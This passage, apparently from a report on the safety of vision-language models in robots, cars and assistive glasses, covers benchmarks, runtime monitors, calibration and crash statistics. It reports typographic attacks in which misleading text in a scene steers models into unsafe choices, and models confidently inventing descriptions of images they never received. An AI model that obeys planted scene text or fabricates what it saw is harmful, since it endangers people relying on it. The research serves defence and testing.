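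The researchers scored models on 450 clips per task using macro-F1, which is high only if a model finds most collisions of each kind and raises few false alarms. The best scores were 56% for current contact (GPT-5.5) and 51% for prediction (Gemini 3.1 Pro). One human expert, given views from several cameras, scored 74% and 75%.

Models were worst at noticing that the robot had hit furniture or a wall. On average they got 21.5% of those clips right, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. In some cases the model reported no contact even when a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm. In the prediction task, about half of the errors on upcoming collisions with the surroundings were predictions that the robot would hit the person instead. Hitting a shelf can still hurt someone, and a humanoid that hits a door frame may fall. The simulated robot was Boston Dynamics'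 four-legged Spot. A humanoid can bump into things in more ways, so it is probably harder to work out which part of its body is near which object.

Adding depth images did not reliably help, but an overhead map of the robot's and person's movements cut false alarms sharply. With ordinary images from the robot's arm and the person's head, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised an alarm in 34% of near misses and GPT-5.5 in 77%. If a robot passes close to people 20 times an hour, that is about 7 needless stops an hour with Gemini and 15 with GPT-5.5. With the map, Gemini's rate fell to 6%, but it became very poor at recognising collisions already in progress, so a monitor would need both the map and the ordinary images.

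There is also little time to stop. The clips of coming collisions with a person end between 0.17 s and 0.67 s before contact. The robot arm in the earlier worked example takes 0.2 s to react and another 0.5 s to brake from 1 m/s, so even a perfect warning 0.67 s before contact would only reduce the force of the impact.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on real recordings of a robot moving among people. GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time about whether the robot was within 1 m of someone, compared with 50% for guessing. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24), which suggests that the errors come from poor spatial understanding rather than the look of simulated images. TouchSafeBench tests whether a model can recognize and predict contact, but the model's answers never control the robot.

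MovSafeBench sets an easier task, in which a model chooses whether it is safe to go left, right or straight ahead. In *Towards Safer Mobile Agents*, Taniguchi, Saito and Hashimoto (2026) used image-editing software to insert hazards such as cyclists, dogs and rocks into 400 photos from cars and guide-dog robots, making 7,254 test images. Seven open models averaged 41.4%, and people averaged 77.1%. The gap was widest for moving objects, where models scored 24.8% and people 87.8%. These images require the model to tell from a still image which way something is heading and pass behind it.

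The benchmark's answer key is less certain than TouchSafeBench's. People agreed with it on only 61% of the unedited photos, and there is no option to stop, which would often be the safest choice. The models tested were also fairly small. The benchmark tests whether models recognize hazards on a path and involves no contact or moving robot.

Tests of behaviour go further, because the model's output moves something. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) runs VLAs on simulated manipulation tasks and checks the recorded movement against safety rules, separately from whether the task succeeded. Each rule $\phi$ gives a margin $\rho(\phi)$, and the run is safe only if the smallest margin among the rules that apply is not negative:

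$$\min_{\phi} \rho(\phi) \ge 0$$

If a rule limits contact force to 20 N, a run that peaks at 23 N has a margin of −3 N and fails, however gentle the rest of it was. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one rule. The simulated scenes contain no people, so these figures cover damage to objects, surroundings and the robot.

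The same survey mentions a test on real hardware in which a frontier model moved a robot's gripper directly. The researchers stopped the test after unsafe actions damaged the equipment.

### Handing over a knife

Suppose a cook tells a humanoid robot, "Pass me the small knife on the left." For each step of the handover, the table lists the spatial judgement involved and a check that could catch a mistake without relying on the model's own confidence.

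| Step | Spatial judgement | What can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Whose left, and which knife is smaller | The robot points at the knife and waits for a yes |
| Reach | Where the knife lies, to about 1 cm | A depth camera, then touch sensors in the fingers |
| Grasp | Which end is the handle, and where the knife balances | A second detector for the handle; a wrist sensor for the balance |
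| Carry | Whether the path is clear and the blade points away from people | A separate person detector; the balance controller |
| Offer | Where the cook's hand is, and which way the handle points | Hand tracking and a check of the angle |
| Release | Whether the cook has a firm hold | A force sensor in the wrist |
| Withdraw | Whether the cook's fingers are clear | Low limits on force and speed |

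The check at the offer is simple geometry. If $\mathbf{h}$ points along the knife from blade to handle and $\mathbf{r}$ points from the knife to the cook's hand, the robot extends its arm only when

$$\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{h}||\mathbf{r}|} > \cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$$

This check catches a badly turned wrist, but not a model that has mistaken the blade for the handle. That mistake reverses $\mathbf{h}$, so the check passes when the blade points at the cook. This is why the table requires a second detector at the grasp. A simpler solution is to give the robot only knives with brightly marked handles.

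Vision is also a poor guide to when the robot should let go. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 picks out key moments in a video with 91.3% accuracy and a mean timing error of 0.96 s. A knife dropped from 1 m reaches the floor in 0.45 s, less than half that error. The wrist sensor can detect within a few hundredths of a second that the cook has taken the knife's weight, so the final decision to release should be based on its reading.

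Holding on too long is dangerous in a different way, since the cook may pull. A standing robot of mass $m$ starts to tip when a horizontal pull at height $z$ exceeds

$$F = \frac{mgd}{z}$$

where $d$ is how far its toes extend in front of its centre of mass. With 60 kg, 12 cm and 1.2 m, that is about 59 N, roughly the weight of a 6 kg bag. A firm tug could bring the robot forward onto the cook unless it leans back, steps or lets go.

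If an emergency stop occurs as the robot offers the knife, the arm should freeze with its grip closed while the legs keep the robot standing. The stop must not cut the power or open the hand. The developer could also avoid most of these steps by having the robot put the knife down on the worktop and move back. This takes a few seconds longer, but the cook never has to reach towards a blade the robot is holding.

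### Workplaces first, homes later?

The case for starting in workplaces is that employers can reduce the risk without relying on the model. They can fence off an area, which works just as well when the VLM is wrong. They can also keep the floor flat, limit the robot to a few known objects and train everyone who goes near it. Developers can then collect thousands of hours of data on falls, stops and dropped objects before the robot is used around children.

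The fall calculation suggests that this takes about 3.8 m of clear space around the robot. A robot 1.7 m tall can land on anything within 1.7 m, and an inattentive person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.1 m during the 1.3 s it takes to topple. This requirement is separate from the protective separation distance, which assumes that the robot can brake. A warehouse can mark out a zone of this size, but most kitchens are narrower than that.

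Working in homes also requires more judgement from the model. Jindal and colleagues cite figures showing that typically more than half of preventable deaths in the United States happen at home, with falls, poisoning and burns among the main causes. These hazards depend on context, and limiting the robot's force doesn't prevent them. Homes also have children, pets and older people who can't step back quickly, and nobody there has the job of watching the robot. Google DeepMind tells prospective testers that it hasn't tried its models on every robot and that they are responsible for safe use. A factory's safety staff can take on that responsibility, but a family would be relying on the maker. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes such machines as still far from ready for the home.

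Safety controls in a workplace depend on the company running it, and one robot maker's handling of safety is already in dispute. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Whoever is right, outside assessors should ask for the raw records of force tests and falls, so that they don't have to rely on a maker listening to its own safety staff.

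Early deployment is reasonable where a fence keeps people out of reach of a falling robot and no task depends on the model noticing a hazard. Once workers share the space, no fence protects them from the model's mistakes, so its weak results on contact and on noticing danger unprompted become a safety problem. Years of safe work behind a fence are little evidence that a robot will be safe in a home, because it has never had to notice a toddler under the table. Before selling to families, a developer needs to run the robot in a furnished test home with trained adults moving freely around it, and count every fall, unwanted contact and hazard it fails to notice.

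## Limiting the harm from bad input and wrong output

Most of the tests described so far used clear images. In daily use, cameras get dirty, face low sun or stop sending images, and the scene may contain signs that mislead the model. A kitchen robot's camera, for example, will eventually steam up, and the model may keep directing the robot as if the image were clear. Better training won't remove every resulting error, so the system needs safeguards that keep a wrong output from injuring someone.

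### Answers without a usable image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, introduced DriveBench, which degrades driving images in 15 ways, including darkness, fog, motion blur and lost cameras. People's accuracy dropped sharply on the degraded images, while most of the 12 VLMs scored about the same as before. When the researchers replaced the images with black ones, GPT-4o answered 59.5% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly, compared with 59.0% with the real images and about 33% for random guessing. The questions mention which camera shows an object and where in the image it is, which is often enough to infer how it is moving. Some models did need the images. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without them.

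When the question mentioned the problem with the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points in darkness and with failed cameras, and by 9 points in fog. Scores fell partly because models more often answered that they couldn't tell from the image, which is better behaviour. Some models can evidently recognise a bad image but don't act on it unless the question mentions the problem. A developer could therefore have a separate check add a line such as "left camera not working" to the model's input.

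GPT-4o is an old model, but *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* found similar behaviour in five small, mostly newer ones. On questions from French driving theory tests, glare, fog, blur or a partly covered lens lowered no model's score by more than about 2 points. On questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where they are, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare, but only to 40.6% in fog. A test made up of questions that can be answered from driving knowledge would miss this weakness.

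Software added the glare and fog in that test, whereas *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from real fog, rain and snow, and gave the models lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. Many models chose cautious actions, such as slowing down, but were poor at identifying where the danger was and which paths were safe. Slowing down is often right, but a car may still steer towards a danger it hasn't located.

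The reasons generated by driving models don't mention the fog either. In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), two NVIDIA researchers ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving clips with added noise, fog and changes in brightness. Its output included phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear", worded just as confidently for corrupted images as for clean ones. Under the heaviest noise, the average error of its paths rose only from 2.00 m to 2.30 m, but 70.6% of the paths moved by more than 5 m, measured as a combined distance over all 64 points of the path. That works out at roughly $5/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.6$ m per point, which is more than is safe when the car passes a cyclist.

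The effect of degraded camera images on robots depends heavily on the task. In simulated manipulation tests reported in *StableVLA* (2026), the heaviest fog cut the success rate on long tasks from 93.2% to 17.8% but left it above 98% on a set of object-handling tasks. The heaviest blur cut the success rate on the long tasks to 0.4%.

A system can also lose the image, for instance when an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, even inventing details such as licence plates. With the extra instructions common in model testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. A blind person whose photo didn't upload could therefore hear a convincing but invented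 description of the street.

According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), models answer questions about a blank or unrelated image as if it showed what the question describes, because their training never covers what to do with such images.

### Misleading text and patterns

A multimodal model reads text in a scene through the same camera as everything else, so it may treat a poster or a sticker as an instruction. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes tests in which misleading text led models to make unsafe choices in up to 81.8% of driving trials and 68.1% of drone landings. The tests used GPT-4o and an open model, mostly with driving photos and simulators, but printed text also misled a small robotic car in a university building.

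Patterns without words can mislead a system too. UC Irvine (2025) reports that, in tests of traffic sign recognition in popular consumer cars, coloured patterns could hide real signs from some systems or make others detect signs that weren't there. Many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. This makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one, presumably because the system stores the false sign as well.

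The same errors can happen without an attacker, for example when a van carries an advertisement showing a stop sign. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces part of the problem to a widely used type of image encoder, in which irrelevant text shifts the encoder's representation of an object towards the meaning of the text. Weakening the parts of the encoder that cause this shift made object recognition more robust without further training.

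A robot needs to follow some of the text it sees, such as a note that says the microwave is out of order, so it can't defend itself by ignoring all text. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested six existing defences and found that these made models ignore many useful signs. Their own method separates perceiving the scene from deciding what to do and, between the two steps, assesses how far to trust each visual cue. They report that it kept more than 95% of the useful cues and let through about 3% of the misleading ones. These figures come from the researchers' own dataset, and a determined attacker would adapt to the defence.

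*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) takes text that might sway the model's answer, replaces it with two different sets of unrelated words in turn, and compares the resulting answers. The method recovered 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that misleading text had spoiled and harmed 0.5% to 1.1%, but asking the model twice takes time that a moving car may not have. A car can also compare a sign with its map, but the map can't confirm a sign that a road crew put up that morning.

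### Checking the input

The earliest of several possible safeguards is to check the images before the model uses them. Simple software can detect a black or blurred frame, or a camera that has stopped responding. It also needs to check each frame's timestamp, because a frozen image can be sharp but several seconds old. For smart glasses, the software should confirm that the photo arrived before it passes on an answer.

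Fog and glare are harder to detect because they worsen gradually and may affect only the part of the image that contains the hazard. In March 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation of the system meant to detect poor camera visibility in 3.2 million Tesla vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA is concerned that the system didn't detect glare, dust and similar conditions, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It had reports of nine incidents that may be connected, one of them fatal. Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated version might have affected three of the nine. The investigation is not a finding of a defect, but it shows why developers should test the input check itself, measuring how often it misses poor visibility and whether it responds within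 a set time.

The check is more useful if it estimates how far the cameras can see, because the car can then adjust its speed. Suppose fog limits visibility to 100 m and the wet road allows braking at 5 m/s². With a 0.5 s delay before braking, a car at 130 km/h needs about 148 m to stop. It has to slow to about 105 km/h to stop within the 100 m it can see.

Cleaning up the images is a less reliable remedy. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters on Alpamayo-R1's input, and none gave a statistically significant improvement. The filters helped when the corruption had moved the path a lot, but made things worse in the more common case where it had moved the path only a little.

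### Declining to answer

If an image passes the input check, the model can still abstain, which means declining to answer or act when the evidence is too weak. That requires a confidence score that is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To measure this, testers sort $N$ answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With $n_b$ answers in group $b$, the expected calibration error is

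$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

On the object questions in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was nearly 13 points lower in glare than with clean images, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 49.5% to 63.4%. If the model was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE. That sum hardly changed, from about 92% with clean images to 93% in glare.

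Abstention also depends on how well the uncertainty score ranks answers. The researchers measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the object questions, this happened 65% of the time with clean images and 52% of the time in glare. Random scores would give 50%. In glare, a system that withheld this model's most uncertain answers would be choosing which answers to withhold almost at random.

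A separate check may do better, at least when the image is blank or irrelevant. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses an independent image encoder to measure how well the question matches parts of the image, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. Across 14 VLMs, the best combination of checks reduced the share of answers given without relevant visual evidence from 57–75% to about 6–7%. Such a check can confirm that a photo shows a staircase, but not that the model counted the steps correctly.

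### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable score into a range or a set of answers with a known error rate. Suppose a developer has 999 recordings of pedestrians whose true distances are known. The developer calculates how much the model overestimated each distance, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To allow a 1% error rate, the developer takes the 990th error. If it is 3 m, the car treats a pedestrian who the model estimates is 25 m away as if she were 22 m away. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 m to stop, so it has just enough room.

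In general, with $n$ calibration examples and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the developer sets the limit $\hat{q}$ at the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The prediction set $C(x)$ for a new input $x$ contains every answer $y$ whose score $s(x,y)$, which measures how badly $y$ fits the model's output, is within the limit:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q}\,\}, \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

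The inequality on the right is the coverage guarantee. It holds for any model, even a bad one, because a bad model gets wider ranges. The proof assumes only that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, which makes all 1,000 cases interchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 99%.

That assumption fails in fog if the developer calibrated in clear weather. If fog makes the model overestimate by 8 m, the new errors will mostly rank near the top, and the 3 m allowance will be too small. The developer can't detect this from the calculation. Calibrating separately for fog, night and rain can help, but the input check then has to identify the conditions correctly.

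The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 10% of drives are at night, coverage could be 99% overall with 100% by day and only 90% at night. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the maximum quoted earlier for severe misses on highways, the developer would need at least 9,999 calibration examples to get a finite limit.

For questions with a few possible answers, the method returns a set of answers. Glasses at a crossing could give an answer only when the set contains just one, such as "don't walk", and otherwise say that they can't see the signal. But the 1% error rate applies to all cases together, not to the given answers alone. If the glasses answer in 20% of cases and all the errors fall there, 5% of their answers are wrong.

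A moving car can't simply abstain, because doing nothing means continuing along its last path. If the VLM only supplies hints, the car can drive on without one, but if the VLM controls the car, each abstention has to trigger another action.

### Checking the planned path

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the model's output during operation and can overrule it. Waymo has an "independent onboard validation layer", partly based on AI, that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer blocks it.

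A collision check can be short. For an object at distance $d$ in the car's path, the braking the car will need is

$$a_{\text{needed}} = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vT)}$$

At 50 km/h with a 0.5 s delay, the example car must brake at 5.3 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 25 m away, which is within its limit of 7 m/s². If the pedestrian is 20 m away, the car would need 7.4 m/s² and could not stop in time. A monitor therefore has to intervene before the required braking reaches the car's limit. It also has to be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that a safeguard that adds delay can make a correct decision useless.

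The monitor can make similar checks for speed, steering limits, red lights and lane boundaries. None of these checks depends on why the model chose the path. But the monitor can check for collisions only with objects that are reported to it or that it detects itself. If neither the driving model nor the monitor has detected a pedestrian, a path that would hit her passes the check. The monitor also can't catch a danger that no rule covers. It would let a car drive past the burning vehicle described earlier, and a car that enters a junction on green breaks no signal rule even if an officer has told it to stop. Rules can also block the right action, for example when an officer waves a car through a red light.

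Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest monitoring the model's written reasons instead. When added noise or fog changed Alpamayo-R1's stated reason, its path moved about five times as far as when the reason stayed the same. An alarm triggered by a changed reason caught 79% of the large path changes under mild noise, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63%, and false alarms rose to 27%. The alarm compares the model's reasons for a clean and a corrupted version of the same image, but a car on the road doesn't have both versions. The researchers propose comparing successive frames but haven't tested this.

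### One network or separate components

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that boundaries between components cause errors of their own. Suppose a detector passes each pedestrian to the planner as a box with a position and a speed. If a pedestrian is looking at her phone and has one foot off the kerb, the box omits both facts. The planner receives only the information that an engineer chose to include in the box, and more training data cannot change that choice. A single network can also learn all the steps together to improve driving.

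Waymo has moved from many small modules to a few large models, and it prefers to let data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". But it objects to a network that goes from pixels to steering with no check in between, because both engineers and outsiders would find the network's decisions hard to understand. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo's compromise, in which the parts of the model exchange rich internal vectors and train together, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can check.

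This answers the objection about lost information, because the planner doesn't have to rely on the simplified output. But a monitor that mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid object can overrule a better plan and brake in front of another car. Operators could help settle the dispute by publishing how often the monitor intervened per million miles and how often replaying the scene without the intervention leads to a crash. If the monitor causes more harm than it prevents, the supporters of a single network are right about that monitor. Without such figures, a separate check is the safer choice for a car with no driver, since nobody on board can catch the network's mistakes.

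It is unclear how independent Waymo's validation layer is of the model it checks. The component of the model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer gets its list of objects from that component, it can catch a bad plan but not a pedestrian the component missed. An assessor should ask which sensors, detectors and training data the layer shares with the model.

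### When two components miss the same hazard

Suppose two components each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

or 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose that 5% of the first component's misses have a cause, such as low sun, that also blinds the second. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two miss rates and $\beta$ for this shared fraction, the joint rate is

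$$p_1\big(\beta + (1-\beta)\,p_2\big) = 0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001) \approx 0.000051$$

or about 1 in 20,000. The pair is still 20 times better than one component alone, but 50 times worse than the independent calculation suggests.

Improving the second component hardly reduces the joint miss rate. If it missed only 1 hazard in 10,000, the joint rate would still be about 1 in 20,000. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% instead would lower it to about 1 in 91,000. A developer therefore gains more from a radar that detects cars in fog than from a better detector that uses the same camera. Even different sensors share some causes of failure. Yan and colleagues note that fog and snow degrade lidar as well as cameras, while radar is less affected but gives only coarse positions. Two components can also share a power supply, an outdated map, or training data in which nobody labelled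 people in wheelchairs.

The shared fraction is hard to measure. A test with 100,000 hazards would produce about 100 misses by the first component, and the second would also miss about 5 of those. The 95% confidence interval for the shared fraction would run from about 1.6% to 11%. The pair would comfortably meet the limit of one severe miss in 10,000 at the low end of that range but fail it at the high end. Testers can learn more by collecting cases that the first component missed and running only those through the second.

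### Safe states

When a check fails, the system needs to enter a safe state, a condition in which the risk is acceptably low. Stopping doesn't always qualify, because a stationary car in a live traffic lane endangers the people inside it and the traffic behind. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars had stopped as a precaution.

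On a narrow street, a stopped car may also block an ambulance and so harm someone who was never near the car. A side street or parking bay is a better place to stop, but the car needs to sense its surroundings to reach one. While its sensors still work, it can plan a fallback path several times a second, then follow the latest one if they fail. From 50 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about 7 s and 48 m, and conditions on the road may change in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 2 s and 14 m but makes a rear-end collision more likely. The right choice depends on what failed and what is behind the car.

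The natural safe state for smart glasses is silence, and the crossing protocol above uses it while the user is in the road. Silence becomes dangerous when the user has been relying on continuous guidance. If the tones keeping a blind pedestrian on a straight line stop halfway across, she may not know whether she is on course or the device has failed. The device should play a short, distinctive sound when guidance ends, and the product should never make her depend on continuous guidance while she is crossing.

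| Setting | Simplest response to a failure | Possible harm | Better response, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stop in the lane | Rear-end collision, blocked ambulance | Leave the traffic lane on a path planned before the failure |
| Smart glasses | Fall silent | User stranded in the road | A distinctive "guidance off" sound; no reliance on guidance while crossing |
| Robot arm | Stop and lock the joints | A hand stays trapped under the gripper | Stop, then let a person push the arm away |

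A humanoid has to kneel before its power goes off. In all these settings, the developer should choose a safe state for each place and activity rather than one for the whole product.

### Handing over to a person

The last safeguard is a person who takes over. That person needs time to notice the alert, understand the scene and act. If a driver needs 5 s for this, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 m before the driver acts. In fog with 100 m of visibility, the car would reach a stationary vehicle first. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in further crashes, the system either didn't detect its degraded state or didn't alert the driver "with adequate time for the driver to react". Handover suits problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, if the alert comes while the car can still drive safely.

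The person can also fail for the same reason as the system. A driver looks through the same fog as the cameras. A sighted volunteer who helps a blind person through smart glasses sees the same blurred picture as the model, over the same phone connection. A remote operator can't help a car in a tunnel with no signal. The redundancy calculation treats the person as another component, with a miss rate and a fraction of failures shared with the system. Both probably increase the longer the system has worked without needing help.

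Developers can measure how reliably drivers take over by triggering unexpected handovers in a simulator after an hour of uneventful driving, and recording how many drivers respond correctly before the time runs out. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to reach a safe state by itself, so the handover should start early enough to leave time for that too.

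## Learning from real-world operation

Developers can only test for failures they have thought of. Operating these systems on real roads and pavements reveals others, and it gives the only direct evidence of how often people get hurt. But serious injuries are rare, so measuring their rate requires extensive operation.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

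$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier limits for a model with no wrong answers on 1,050 benchmark questions and for glasses with no false "walk" messages in 3,000 cases.

US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an early official estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles.

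Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. After one death, it would need about 431 million miles to support the same claim.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the first calculation. It still makes no separate claim about deaths, because it considers that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it operates.

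### Comparing like with like

Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact. Crash statistics for human drivers, by contrast, come from police reports, which omit most scrapes and about a third of injury crashes.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and events that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged left 736 crashes. Of these, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, giving a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so by this comparison Waymo's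 crash rate was 83% higher.

The researchers then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that only 64 of the 372 crashes would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases. Including only those 64 lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

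Road type also affects the comparison, because the national death rate covers all roads, including rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues therefore excluded freeways from the human figures and used only the urban areas where Waymo operated. In their data, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half the distance calculated from the national rate.

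Part of that difference comes from counting drivers rather than deaths. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A company counts how many of its own cars crash, so the human rate has to be based on crashed vehicles too. Waymo gives the national police-reported figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

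Excluding crashes that other drivers caused can hide dangerous behaviour. If a self-driving car brakes for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it, the second driver will usually get the blame, so the crash would be excluded. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers' cars. The 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the true difference could be small. Including every crash avoids having to decide who caused it.

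### Waymo's record

The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026, while the IIHS study's end in 2024.

| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
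| Teoh and colleagues | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The first row is based on about 3 serious crashes by Waymo vehicles, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few Waymo crashes, chance could account for some of the gap. But even at the upper end of the 95% interval, about 9 crashes, Waymo's rate would be 85% lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. It compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, and weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

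Waymo's measured safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this gap. Most of it probably comes from the choice of area, because Waymo weights the human rate towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by the IIHS method.

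Another objection is that Waymo's injury figures may be lower because empty cars have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars in reportable crashes were empty. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures show a similar reduction, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference in injuries.

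These comparisons include all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. That is reasonable for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but Teoh and colleagues stress that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe". The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and about 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

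### Tesla's nine reports

Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in roughly 500,000 miles in Austin between July and November 2025. In the TechSpot article *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compares this rate of one crash per 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which makes Tesla's rate look about nine times higher.

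The nine events include hitting an animal, a collision in a parking lot and an impact while reversing. Many drivers wouldn't report these to the police. The human figure also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, since 1.9 per million miles is one per 526,000 miles.

Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of reports across all companies involved crashes serious enough for a police report. At that rate, about two of Tesla's nine reports would qualify, or 4 per million miles, close to the 3.5 they calculate for human drivers in Austin. But the share may be higher for Tesla, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. If all nine qualified, Tesla's rate would be 18 per million miles, about five times the human rate.

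Tesla's cars also had safety monitors on board, who may have prevented other crashes. Tesla redacted so much of its reports that outsiders can't classify the nine crashes properly, so the crashes don't show that its cars are nine times worse than human drivers, or that they are as good.

### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. In one case, a car drove around the left side of a bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

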